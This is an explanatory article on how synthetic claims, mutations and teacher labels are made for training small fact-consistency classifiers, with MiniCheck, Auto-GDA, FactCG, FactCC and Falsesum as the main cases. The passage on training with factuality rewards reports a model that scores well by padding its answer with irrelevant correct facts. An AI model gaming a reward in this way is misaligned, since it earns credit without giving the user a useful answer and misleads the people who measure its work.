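# Synthetic training data for fact-consistency classifiers: generated claims, mutations and teacher labels

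## What a fact-consistency classifier does and why its training data is made by machine

A fact-consistency classifier is a model that estimates whether one piece of text, the evidence, supports another, the claim. The evidence may be an article that a language model has summarised, or a user's question together with the passages that a search step retrieved for it. The claim is a sentence or passage, usually written by a language model. Developers use these classifiers to catch hallucinations, which here means statements in a model's answer that its source material does not support.

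The verdict is one of two labels. Leemann, Petridis and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-GDA*, give the usual definition: a claim is supported (label 1) only if all the information in it follows directly from the evidence, and unsupported (label 0) if it contradicts the evidence or goes beyond it. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, phrase the same idea as a test on a reader, who should be willing to affirm that the claim is true according to the document. Take this piece of evidence:

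> The Leeds plant opened in March 2011. It makes hospital pumps and employs 240 people.

The claim "The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps." is supported. The claim "The Leeds plant opened in 2011. It exports to Norway." is unsupported. Its first sentence is supported, but the evidence contains nothing about exports, and one unsupported part makes the whole claim unsupported. The label describes only the relation between the claim and the evidence, so this claim is unsupported even if the plant does export to Norway, and a claim that faithfully repeats a mistaken document is supported.

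The task descends from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. NLI datasets usually label each hypothesis as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", which means that the premise neither establishes nor rules it out. "The Leeds plant employs 90 people" would be a contradiction, and the sentence about Norway would be neutral. Work on fact consistency labels both "unsupported". *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers trained partly on synthetic data, justifies this on the grounds that outright contradictions are rare in the model outputs that need checking.

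### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

The classifier outputs a score, normally between 0 and 1, that represents the probability that the claim is supported. A threshold turns the score into a label, and the common default is 0.5. If the pumps claim scores 0.93 and the Norway claim 0.41, the default threshold labels both correctly. If the Norway claim scored 0.62 instead, which is plausible because its first half is true, it would wrongly pass. When there are several documents, *MiniCheck* takes the best verdict among them, which assumes that no claim needs evidence from two documents at once.

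A fixed threshold does not work equally well on every dataset. According to *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), a threshold of 0.5 might give a recall (the share of hallucinations detected) of 90% on one dataset and 60% on another. Researchers therefore report both threshold-dependent and threshold-independent measures of performance.

Balanced accuracy depends on it. It is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims:

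balanced accuracy = ½ × [ TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) ]

Here TP and FN count the supported claims that the classifier labels correctly and incorrectly, and TN and FP do the same for unsupported claims. The averaging matters because the classes are rarely the same size. In RAGTruth, a dataset of language-model responses in which people marked the unsupported passages, 1,732 of the 2,675 test responses have no marked passages. A classifier that always answered "supported" would be right on 65% of the test set, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

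Two models with the same average can also make different kinds of errors. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and a cheaper model from Perplexity on that test set, and both averaged 82.7%. Perplexity's model was right on 96.8% of the clean responses but only 68.5% of the hallucinated ones, while GPT-6 Sol was right on 71.2% and 94.1% respectively. Perplexity's model is the better choice for someone who wants few false alarms, but someone checking medical summaries would probably want GPT-6 Sol.

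ROC-AUC measures how well a classifier ranks claims, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three supported claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and two unsupported ones score 0.65 and 0.2, five of the six pairs are in the right order, and the ROC-AUC is 0.83. Balanced accuracy on the same five claims is 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 83% at 0.68. A high ROC-AUC is therefore useful mainly to someone who has some labelled examples for setting the threshold. The literature on synthetic data uses both metrics, and readers can infer little about one score from the other.

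### Why the classifier should be small

A large language model with a suitable prompt can do this job well, but the number of checks is a problem. *MiniCheck* gives the example of FActScore, which scores long answers by splitting them into single facts and looking each one up. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 such facts, and FActScore compares each with five documents, so one biography requires 130 to 205 checks.

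At 2024 prices, running GPT-4 over a benchmark of about 13,000 claims cost $107, while the best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, cost $0.24 in rented computing time and was almost as accurate. At those rates, checking one biography would have cost one to two dollars with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with the MiniCheck model. The gap was still large in the October 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, where checking the 2,675 RAGTruth responses cost $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol and $0.09 with the Perplexity model, a ratio of about 120 at equal balanced accuracy. The Perplexity model is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts and writes no text. It has 27 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as the MiniCheck model.

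Smaller models also perform well. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic claims and measured 84.0% balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, though on a different selection of items from Liu's. Si and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter classifier cost $0.10 to run on 1,200 samples, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. The savings were smaller for the checkers in *InFi-Check* (2026), which reason through a claim sentence by sentence and cost about a third to a sixth as much as closed language models.

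Speed matters as much as cost, and an NLI encoder is faster because it needs only one pass over the input, while a language model that writes out its verdict produces it token by token. When Leemann and colleagues timed batches of 50 checks, an NLI encoder took 2.1 seconds and GPT-4o took 20.5. The 435-million-parameter encoder in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) also fits in less than a gigabyte of graphics memory.

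That difference determines whether a check can sit between a language model and its user. When used as a filter, the classifier scores each answer before the system delivers it, and the system withholds or rewrites any that fail. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that this check has to run within the user's request. It also cites figures from RAGTruth, where 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contained unsupported content, as did more than half of the responses from weaker models of that generation.

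The other use is in training language models, with the classifier's score as the reward. In an early version, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) rewarded a summariser with the logarithm of the entailment probability that an NLI classifier gave its summary. More recently, in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model can score every sentence of an answer, and the reward is the share of sentences that score at or above a threshold. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average, so every training step requires many verdicts. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, consider large models impractical for this purpose.

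Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* with VeriScore, a checking method that relies on web search and a language model and took two minutes per response. They had to get it under five seconds before they could train with it, and did so by running its steps in parallel rather than shrinking the model.

Rewarding a language model demands more of a checker than filtering does, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. *FARCA* (2026) points out that a wrong verdict becomes a wrong update. Correct verdicts can also reward poor answers. When Chen and colleagues rewarded factual precision alone, the answers became short and lacked detail. Rewarding detail as well still allowed a model to score well with irrelevant facts. In one early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney,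 then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### Why the existing labelled data falls short

Small models need training examples, but models trained on standard NLI datasets do badly at checking what language models write. Two of these datasets, MNLI and ANLI, together contain hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, and adding more NLI data or more parameters does not seem to help much. On the benchmark in *MiniCheck*, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million examples from a mixture of NLI datasets reached a balanced accuracy of 61.0%, while a model a fourteenth of its size, trained on ANLI alone, reached 61.4%.

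Leemann and colleagues isolate the cause better. They tested DeBERTa, an encoder already trained on a large collection of language tasks, on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Its ROC-AUC was 0.530, barely above chance. After further training on human-labelled examples from the same source, it reached 0.890. The encoder was already large enough for the task but had lacked the right training examples.

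NLI premises are typically short, whereas retrieved evidence is long and arrives in a template with the question and numbered passages, from a knowledge base that may cover tax law or pump maintenance. People wrote the NLI hypotheses, often leaving artefacts that a model can exploit without comparing the texts. The claims a fact-consistency classifier must check contain several statements at once, and their errors are subtle because a fluent language model made them. Support for a claim may also depend on sentences that are far apart. In one *MiniCheck* example, a summary says that experts disagree with airlines about whether weather and labour problems are beyond the airlines' control. In the transcript, the expert agrees with the airlines about weather and disputes only their claim about labour. A model that matches the summary against one sentence at a time will miss this error.

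The direct remedy would be to have people label real model outputs from each new domain. A review of existing labels by Seo and colleagues gives an idea of the work involved. They collected 1,749 labelled examples from 14 benchmarks, ran four language models over them, and set aside 344 in which at least one model had contradicted the human label with reasoning that three other models judged sound. Two authors then examined each of these, taking about four minutes per example, and agreed in 52.4% of cases. Seo and colleagues judged 117 of the original labels wrong and another 159 examples ambiguous, together about 16% of the collection.

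The agreement figure comes from the hardest fifth of the material, so it understates how well people do on ordinary cases, and the authors warn against applying the 16% to the full benchmarks. Even so, labeling by hand is slow. The synthetic part of the MiniCheck training set has about 14,000 examples. At four minutes each, one person would need more than 900 hours to label that many, without a second opinion on any of them. The resulting data would also fit only one mixture of domains.

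Some of the disagreement would remain however careful the annotators were. The largest group of ambiguous examples were ambiguous because of context, such as a document that leaves out the full name a claim uses. Others were ambiguous because of wording, background knowledge, or numbers. For example, reasonable annotators will differ on whether the Leeds text supports the claim "The plant employs about 250 people".

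### What synthetic data assumes, and how the pipeline makes it

Manufactured examples for a new domain are useful only if the labels mean the same thing there as elsewhere. Leemann and colleagues state this as an assumption of covariate shift. Let e be the evidence, c the claim and y the label. The distribution of evidence and claims, p(e, c), may differ between the source domain, where labelled data exists, and the target domain, where the classifier will work, but the probability of a label given the two texts, p(y | e, c), must be the same in both. For example, the Leeds evidence and the Norway claim may be a typical pair in a manufacturer's archive and an unlikely one in a news corpus, but the claim is unsupported in both.

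This is hard to dispute for clear cases but harder to defend for ambiguous ones. On the 159 ambiguous examples, OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 in macro F1, an average over the two labels on a scale to 100, and the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow slightly different conventions for such cases. If so, p(y | e, c) does shift between benchmarks. The low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the selection favoured examples on which strong models had contradicted the label. Still, a team that wants its classifier to accept "about 250" for 240 cannot count on data from elsewhere to teach it that rule.

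Under this assumption, three functions are enough to describe how the training data is made. A generator G(evidence, example claims, wanted label) is a language model that writes a new claim about a piece of evidence, in the style of the examples and with the requested label. Given the Leeds text and the label 0, it might return the Norway claim. A mutation M(claim) turns one claim into another, for example by paraphrasing it. In Leemann and colleagues' formulation, the edit should keep the label but occasionally fails to, while other methods use edits to change the label on purpose. A teacher T(evidence, claim) returns a certainty score r between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the evidence supports the synthetic claim. The teacher can be another language model or a slower, more complex classifier, and its scores are only rough estimates in the target domain. The resulting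 examples are used to train the student, which is the small classifier. Since G, M and T run before the student is deployed, they can be as slow and expensive as the budget allows.

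## Generating claims whose labels are known from how they were made

A developer can choose a label first and then write a claim that fits it. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) calls this conditioning on the label. In TrueTeacher, by contrast, the text comes first, and a teacher model then labels summaries that other models wrote without a target label, which requires comparing each summary with its source. Choosing the label first saves this step and lets the developer set the balance between the two classes, as long as the finished text fits its label.

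### Prompting for a wanted label

Leemann and colleagues generate such claims with a prompt. For each piece of evidence in the target domain, they draw a set of labels at random, with even odds of 0 and 1, and the generator writes a claim for each label. The prompt includes up to four real outputs about the same evidence as examples, and the generator has to match their style, length and wording. These outputs don't need labels, so the method is practical for a company with a question-answering system, which already has plenty of answers but usually no labels for them. Some of the examples will contain hallucinations, so the prompt includes a warning about incorrect information.

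The rest of the prompt depends on the intended label. For a supported claim, the generator may include only information that it can infer directly from the document. For an unsupported claim, it must include at least one plausible-sounding detail that is missing from the document or contradicts it. When it writes several unsupported claims at once, it must alter different facts in different places.

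The evidence about the Leeds plant is that it opened in March 2011, makes hospital pumps and employs 240 people. Given the label 1, the generator might write "Opened in March 2011, the Leeds plant employs 240 people and makes hospital pumps." Given the label 0, it might write "The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps and employs 240 people, most of them engineers." The second claim is unsupported because the evidence doesn't mention engineers.

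Training on prompted claims alone closed most of the gap to human labels. Leemann and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on these claims, and its average ROC-AUC across four tasks rose from 0.708 to 0.858. The same model trained on human-labelled data from the target domains scored 0.885. Nearly all of the gain came from the two question-answering tasks. The score rose from 0.530 to 0.826 on RAGTruth's questions but fell slightly, from 0.876 to 0.872, on SummEdits, a set of document summaries. On LFQA-Verification, which consists of long answers to everyday questions, training on prompted claims gave a higher score than training on human labels (0.934 against 0.909). That comparison involves only 171 human-labelled training examples and 65 test examples, so it is weak evidence that synthetic labels are better.

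Bergeron and colleagues used the same idea on a larger scale and without a target domain. They took 86,024 web documents, had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each in one of 18 styles, and then had it write one claim per document. Half of the claims were meant to be supported by the document, a quarter to contradict it, and a quarter to be impossible to confirm from it.

Because all such prompts give the generator the label, its wording can reveal that label. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* reports this problem with BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. When the intended answer was "false", the model tended to put words such as "only" into the question. A classifier trained on these questions can learn to look for "only" and ignore the passage. Results improved when a model rephrased the question without being given the label.

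The same thing could easily happen with claims about evidence. If the generator turns supported claims into unsupported ones by adding a clause at the end, as in the example about engineers, a classifier may learn to label long sentences with trailing clauses as unsupported. It would then do well on more data from the same generator but badly on real answers.

### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

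One way to prevent this is to keep the claim and change the evidence, so that the same sentence appears in the training data with both labels. A model that reads only the claim then can't tell which label is correct. *MiniCheck* introduced two methods that do this, claim-to-document and document-to-claim.

Claim-to-document starts from about 400 Wikipedia sentences written by people. One of them concerns a caravan of migrants, more than 5,000 of whom were living in a Tijuana stadium that holds 3,000. The method turns it into training examples as follows:

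1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, which are its smallest separate statements. Here they are the number of people staying at the stadium and the stadium's capacity.
2. GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences for each fact. The two sentences must support the fact together, and neither may support it alone. The capacity of 3,000, for instance, can follow from an original capacity of 1,500 and a renovation that doubled it.
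3. GPT-4 composes a one-paragraph news article that includes the content of every pair but does not state the conclusions. This article supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 composes further articles, each time leaving out one sentence from one pair. An article that omits the renovation, for example, does not support a capacity of 3,000.

A last step multiplies the examples. GPT-3.5 merges every possible subset of the atomic facts into a sentence of its own, so a claim with *l* facts yields 2^*l* − 1 subclaims, including the full claim. Each subclaim's label for each article follows from the missing sentence. If the subclaim contains the fact that lost its support, it is unsupported, and otherwise it is supported. For the stadium, the labels look like this:

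| Article | Over 5,000 people were staying there | Capacity of 3,000 | Both facts in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | supported | supported | supported |
| Omits the renovation that doubled the capacity | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Omits the original capacity | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Omits the size of the caravan | unsupported | supported | unsupported |

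Every column contains both labels, and so does every row except the first. To get every label right, a classifier has to compare each fact in the claim with the article, and it has to combine two sentences to check the capacity.

Because these articles are artificial and built from sentence pairs, unlike real evidence, document-to-claim starts from about 300 real news articles of roughly 500 words each. It cuts each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in a sentence of at most 15 words. *MiniCheck* assumes that these summaries are correct, because language models rarely make mistakes with such short texts. The method then splits each summary into atomic facts and merges them into subclaims, as before.

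To produce unsupported examples, the method deletes the chunk's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 judges again whether the remaining text supports each fact, and a subclaim is supported only if all its facts are. Suppose the chunk is the Leeds text and the summary is "The Leeds plant opened in 2011 and makes hospital pumps." Without the sentence about pumps and staff, the text still supports the opening date but not the pumps, so the full summary becomes unsupported. Deleting the sentence about the opening instead leaves "It makes hospital pumps and employs 240 people". Whether this supports a claim about the Leeds plant depends on how GPT-4 interprets "it", which no longer has an antecedent.

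GPT-4 also tests each fact against the other two chunks of the article. News stories often contain the same information in more than one place, so a chunk may support the summary of another chunk even when the wording differs. In one example, the summary of a chunk about delayed films gives the potential cost as $500 million. Another chunk gives an estimated loss of $400 million to $600 million, and GPT-4 accepted it as support.

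The labels in document-to-claim depend on GPT-4's judgment as well as on construction. Deleting a sentence only suggests which facts may have lost their support, and GPT-4 decides whether they have. The construction makes that decision easier because GPT-4 judges one fact against a short text rather than a whole claim against a whole article. This takes many calls, since a chunk of eight sentences with a three-fact summary needs 24 verdicts for the deletions and six more for the other chunks.

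### How well the MiniCheck data worked

The two methods contributed about 7,000 examples each. The best model, based on Flan-T5, trained on 35,000 examples: these 14,000 plus 21,000 from ANLI that earlier entailment models had got wrong. *MiniCheck* tested it on LLM-AggreFact, which at the time combined ten datasets of human-labelled claims, most of them generated by language models. Its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore, the best earlier specialised checker, which had trained on 4.7 million examples. These results are from 2024, and newer models have since scored higher.

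Removing the claim-to-document examples from the training data lowered the score to 72.7%, and removing the document-to-claim examples lowered it to 71.5%. Removing both lowered it to 59.9%, so either half of the synthetic data provides most of the benefit on its own.

The drop of almost 15 points overstates how much the model learned about evidence from the synthetic data, because all these figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5. When the MiniCheck team chose the best threshold for each dataset, the model without synthetic data scored 69.1% and the full model 75.1%, a difference of six points. The synthetic data helped largely by moving scores to the correct side of 0.5, which is useful mainly to developers who have no labelled examples for setting a threshold.

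*MiniCheck* also compared its methods with plain prompting. In the simplified versions, GPT-4 wrote a supporting article for a claim in a single step and then modified it, or wrote a correct summary and then inserted an error. Models trained on this data did worse on held-out examples from the full methods. The model trained on summaries with inserted errors did worse than random guessing on the claim-to-document examples. The test somewhat favors the full methods, because they also produced the held-out examples. But it does show that models don't learn to combine sentences from data made by ordinary prompting, even when GPT-4 is asked to write claims or documents that require it.

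Plain prompting still has the advantage that it is easy to tailor to a particular domain. On the four tasks of Leemann and colleagues, the same MiniCheck model had an average ROC-AUC of 0.732, compared with 0.858 for the DeBERTa model trained on prompted claims. The MiniCheck model had not been trained on those domains, and the two models have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of data is better in general. For a developer with one known domain, though, simple claims about documents from that domain may well be more useful than elaborate claims about news.

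### Building claims from graphs

Synthetic claims can also be too simple. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the supported claims in MiniCheck's document-to-claim data with real model outputs from RAGTruth. They used GPT-4o to list the relations between entities in each document, then counted the connected relations each claim involved, which they call hops. "The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps" has one hop. "The plant that opened in March 2011 makes hospital pumps" has two, because the reader has to link the date to the plant and the plant to its product.

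In the synthetic data, 71% of claims had a single hop and only 6% had three or more. In the real outputs, 43% to 51% of claims had a single hop, depending on the task, and 16% to 25% had three or more. The synthetic data therefore gives a classifier few examples of claims with three or more hops, even though they are common in real outputs.

Lei and colleagues solve this by choosing the number of hops before writing the claim. GPT-4o extracts a graph from the document, with entities as nodes and the relations between them as links. A program picks a chain of three or four links, and GPT-4o writes a short sentence that includes every entity in the chain. The document and this sentence form a supported example. GPT-4o then rewrites the document with one link removed, and the new document and the same sentence form an unsupported example. For the two-hop claim about the Leeds plant, it could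 remove the link between the plant and its product, leaving "The Leeds plant opened in March 2011. It employs 240 people."

They applied this to the documents in MiniCheck's own data and obtained 1,034 examples of each label. A larger set of about 14,600 examples came from HotpotQA and Musique, two datasets of questions that require several facts to answer. GPT-4o turned each question and its answer into a statement, such as "Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were both of the same nationality." The evidence supports this statement only if it gives the nationality of both men. For HotpotQA, they again made the unsupported examples by removing a relation. Musique already includes questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying text, and they used statements made from these as unsupported claims. Seo and colleagues have since built their own multi-hop training data.

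Lei and colleagues added all of this to MiniCheck's training data and tested the resulting models on LLM-AggreFact, which by then had eleven datasets. These are the average balanced accuracies, in percent:

| Base model | MiniCheck, threshold 0.5 | FactCG, threshold 0.5 | MiniCheck, tuned thresholds | FactCG, tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 73.5 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| DeBERTa | 73.1 | 75.6 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
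| Flan-T5 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 76.7 |

*FactCG* reports that its best model outperforms GPT-4o, which scored 75.9. This is true when the developer can tune a threshold for each dataset, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model falls just short. At 0.5, the graph data improved only the DeBERTa model and made no difference to RoBERTa and Flan-T5. With tuned thresholds, all three improved by 1.0 to 3.1 points, so the extra data seems to have helped the models rank claims better without making 0.5 a better cut-off.

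The ablations support this. With tuned thresholds, removing both kinds of graph data lowered scores by 1.9 points for RoBERTa, 1.3 for Flan-T5 and 3.1 for DeBERTa. Removing only one kind lowered them by about a point or less in every case. However, the DeBERTa scores without graph data match those of the MiniCheck DeBERTa model on all eleven datasets. FactCG's DeBERTa model also reads its input in a different format and in longer chunks than MiniCheck's, so the 3.1 points probably include the effect of those changes. The gains for RoBERTa and Flan-T5 are a safer estimate of what the graph data contributes, although Lei and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

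Claims built from branching sub-graphs gave results 0.1 to 0.7 points lower than claims built from simple chains. Lei and colleagues suspect that a branching claim breaks down into several short chains, which makes it easier to check than it looks.

FactCG also tested whether its models combine facts. It took supported claims from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources, kept those that need at least two evidence sentences, and deleted sentences from the documents so that no complete set of evidence remained. A classifier succeeds if it accepts the claim with the full document and rejects it after the deletion. FactCG's DeBERTa model succeeded on 33.9% of these pairs and MiniCheck's on 26.5%. Although the task closely resembles the way both models' training data was made, the FactCG model still accepted more than half of the claims it had accepted before the deletion.

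Elaraby and Maheswari (2025), in *SynClaimEval*, tested graph-based claims on much longer documents. They had GPT-4o write claims directly from a summary of the document, from chains of entities as in *FactCG*, or from chains of arguments that support or oppose one another. One argument-based claim was that salaries are consistently a Senate account's largest expense "despite variations in other spending categories". The graph-based claims improved verification more than the directly written ones and generalised better to other kinds of claim, but the overall gains were modest. A mixture of contradictions and unverifiable statements also worked better than unverifiable statements alone.

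### When the label is wrong anyway

A label fixed before the claim is written is reliable only if the generator follows its instructions. A model asked for a supported claim about the Leeds plant may add that the plant is in the north of England, which is true but not in the evidence. If asked for an unsupported claim, it may write that the plant has operated for over a decade, which a reader in 2026 would probably accept as supported.

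Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Bergeron and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-32B, classify their claims, and removed the 3.5% where its label differed from the intended one. Three annotators checked 540 of Elaraby and Maheswari's directly written claims and agreed with the intended label in 97% to 99% of cases. *MiniCheck* found far more errors. Three members of its team labelled 40 examples from each of its methods, settling disagreements by discussion. The synthetic labels matched the team's for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the document-to-claim examples.

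Part of the difference is that MiniCheck's annotators did not see the synthetic labels, while Elaraby and Maheswari's were checking existing labels, which makes it easier to agree. MiniCheck's examples are also harder by design. Its individual annotators matched the final verdict only 85% and 88% of the time, and many disagreements were about reasonable inferences. For example, one claim was that a woman lived with her future husband in Spean Bridge and later married him there, but the article mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding. With 40 examples per method, the estimates could be off by more than ten points in either direction, but even at the optimistic end, a substantial number of labels were wrong in data that produced a strong classifier.

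Later steps can remove some of these errors. *InFi-Check* links each sentence of a claim to the sentences in the document that are supposed to support it, and three language models vote on whether they do. Leemann and colleagues flipped half of the initial labels for LFQA-Verification before running the rest of their pipeline, which rescores and selects the claims. Only about 10% of the selected data came from the examples with flipped labels, and the final ROC-AUC fell from 0.925 to 0.914.

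Methods that change the evidence have a different problem: a claim often remains supported after a sentence is removed. In claim-to-document generation, only 6% of the sentence pairs failed to support their fact, and 5% of the complete articles failed the check for required content. But 53% of the articles with a sentence left out still supported the claim, and would have carried the wrong label without a check. If an article about the Leeds plant omits the number of staff on each shift but mentions elsewhere that 240 employees received a bonus, the claim about 240 employees may well still be supported.

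*MiniCheck* discards these cases by asking GPT-4 whether the fact follows from the other sentence in its pair together with the claim's other facts. Lei and colleagues count it as an advantage that no language model assigns their labels, because data quality then does not depend on a model's judgement. But it still depends on GPT-4o finding and removing every trace of a relation when it rewrites a document, and their procedure does not test whether it succeeded. GPT-4o has the text it is rewriting as input, so it may do better than a method that drops a sentence blindly, but the 53% rate is still a good reason to check a sample by hand.

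### Why more claims do not always help

If prompting produces useful training data, producing more of it seems an obvious way to improve the classifier. Leemann and colleagues tried this with between half and eight times their usual number of prompted claims. They trained DeBERTa on each set and measured the ROC-AUC:

| Task | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA-Verification | 0.916 | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.896 | 0.868 |
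| SummEdits | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.855 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.783 |
| RAGTruth questions | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.834 | 0.821 |
| Average | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.841 |

The average was highest for the smallest set and fell slightly with every doubling. On the RAGTruth questions, more data helped slightly, up to four times the usual amount. Eight times as much data did not beat the best smaller set on any test, although it cost eight times as much to generate.

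Leemann and colleagues attribute this to repetition. Beyond a certain number of claims, the generator produces very similar ones even at a higher temperature, which makes its word choices more random. The classifier may then overfit, learning patterns specific to the generator's claims and doing worse at the task itself. The survey *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (2024) describes the same problem in other kinds of synthetic data, and the MiniCheck team encountered it when they asked GPT-4 for several articles supporting one claim.

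A short text supports only a limited number of distinct claims. The usual setting for SummEdits was 32 claims per document, so eight times as many means 256. For LFQA-Verification, it means only 32 claims per piece of evidence, yet the score fell further. Repetition is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the drop, and Leemann and colleagues did not measure how similar the claims were or test their explanation separately. The small LFQA-Verification test set may account for some of the difference.

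The survey mainly recommends specifying attributes of each new example in the prompt, such as its topic or style, so that the model does not keep producing its most likely answer. Graphs have a similar effect because each chain of entities requires a different claim. Even so, Lei and colleagues took only a few examples from each sub-graph to avoid duplicates. Bergeron and colleagues largely avoided repetition by writing a single claim per document. That works with 86,024 web pages, but LFQA-Verification has only about 84 pieces of evidence, and a company's knowledge base may not have many more.

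## Editing claims to add variety or introduce errors

A generator that writes many claims about the same text soon starts to repeat itself, so several pipelines also edit the claims they already have. Some edits change the wording and should keep the label. Others change a fact, in order to turn a supported claim into an unsupported one. Take this claim about the Leeds plant:

> The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps and employs 240 people. It opened in March 2011.

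The evidence supports both the original claim and a paraphrase such as "The Leeds factory has a staff of 240 and makes pumps for hospitals. It opened in March 2011." If an edit changes 240 to 420, the evidence no longer supports the claim, even though only one word is different.

A classifier can learn from the paraphrase that a supported claim may use different words from the evidence, and from the changed number that an unsupported claim may match the evidence almost word for word. A classifier that only counted shared words would do badly on both.

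### Editing by rule

The training data for FactCC, an early fact-consistency classifier, came entirely from edits. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, first looked at the mistakes that summarisation models of the time were making. Most involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, while negations and failures of common sense were less frequent. They then wrote rules to imitate these mistakes:

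1. Pick a random sentence from a news article. The article supports it, since it contains it.
2. Translate the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. This back-translation changes the wording and should keep the label.
3. Change the label of the original or the back-translated sentence with one of four edits. These replace a name with another name from the article, replace a number or date with another one, swap one gendered pronoun for another, or negate an auxiliary verb such as "was".
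4. Duplicate or delete a few random words in the claims, so that the classifier gets used to clumsy output.

The rules take little compute, but they are crude. The Leeds claim has no gendered pronoun or auxiliary verb, and Leeds is the only name in the evidence, so three of the four label-changing edits can't be applied. The number swap can be applied, but it produces "employs March 2011 people" because the rules treat dates as numbers. A full news article offers more choices, but the program still picks at random. It also treats people and places as the same kind of name, so in one published example the football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

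Even so, the method produced just over a million training examples, about half with each label, and they worked much better than existing datasets. Kryściński and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small encoder, on these examples and tested it on 503 sentences from real summarisation models, which they had labelled themselves. Its balanced accuracy was 74.15%, compared with 51.5% when the same encoder was trained on MNLI and 52.1% when it was trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

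FactCC is weaker on abstractive summaries, which reword and combine parts of an article instead of copying them. Its supported claims are all single sentences from the article or back-translations of them, so no correct claim in the training data draws on two sentences. That was a reasonable choice in 2019, when summarisation models mostly paraphrased one sentence at a time. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) cites work published after FactCC which found that it did well only on easier test cases, where copied summaries tend to be right and reworded ones wrong. That work also found that FactCC's rule-made errors lacked variety and did not match the errors in more abstractive summaries.

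Utama and colleagues' test suggests that the classifier relies on copying as a sign of support. They sorted FactCC's hand-labelled examples into five groups by how much each claim overlapped with its article. In a group with an overlap of about 0.9 out of 1, a model trained with FactCC data accepted too many false claims and did little better than chance. This is a little surprising, because the swapped names and numbers also come from the article, so FactCC's unsupported claims overlap with it heavily too. The swaps evidently didn't cover enough of the ways a mostly copied sentence can be false. Kryściński and colleagues had already found that most of their classifier's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to notice but hard to write as a rule. The classifier also checks one sentence at a time, so it can't detect errors that depend on another sentence in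 the summary.

### Training a model to write plausible errors

Falsesum replaces the rules with a model that writes false summaries. It needs no examples of false summaries to learn from, only news articles with summaries written by people. The method works as follows, with the Leeds text as the article and "The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps" as the summary:

1. A parser extracts predicates, which describe what happens, and arguments, which describe who or what is involved, where and when. Here the predicates are "open", "make" and "employ", and the arguments include "the Leeds plant", "hospital pumps", "240 people" and "in March 2011". A program shuffles them into two lists.
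2. The program removes some of these pieces from the summary and leaves gaps, for example "The Leeds plant ___ ___."
3. In training, T5, a small language model, receives the lists and the sentence with gaps, and learns to restore the original.
4. To produce a false summary, the program takes the correct pieces ("make" and "hospital pumps") off the lists. T5 still fills the gaps with something plausible, but it no longer has the right material.

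A code in the input sets the kind of error T5 should make. With the code "intrinsic", T5 should combine pieces of the article wrongly. In one example, a sentence about two judges pleading guilty to fraud charges becomes one where many of the children in the story face those charges. With "extrinsic", T5 should add something that isn't in the article. For these cases, the program withholds the correct pieces during training so that T5 learns to make up the missing details.

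This can fail on the Leeds text. With "make" and "hospital pumps" gone, T5 may well write "The Leeds plant employs 240 people", which is true even though the summary is meant to be false. To make this rarer, the program drops one random argument from every fact it extracts. Even so, when Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the false summaries, only 86% of the intrinsic ones and 81% of the extrinsic ones were unsupported. Only 65% of the summaries written with the extrinsic code contained the intended kind of error, probably because copying from the lists was easier than inventing something.

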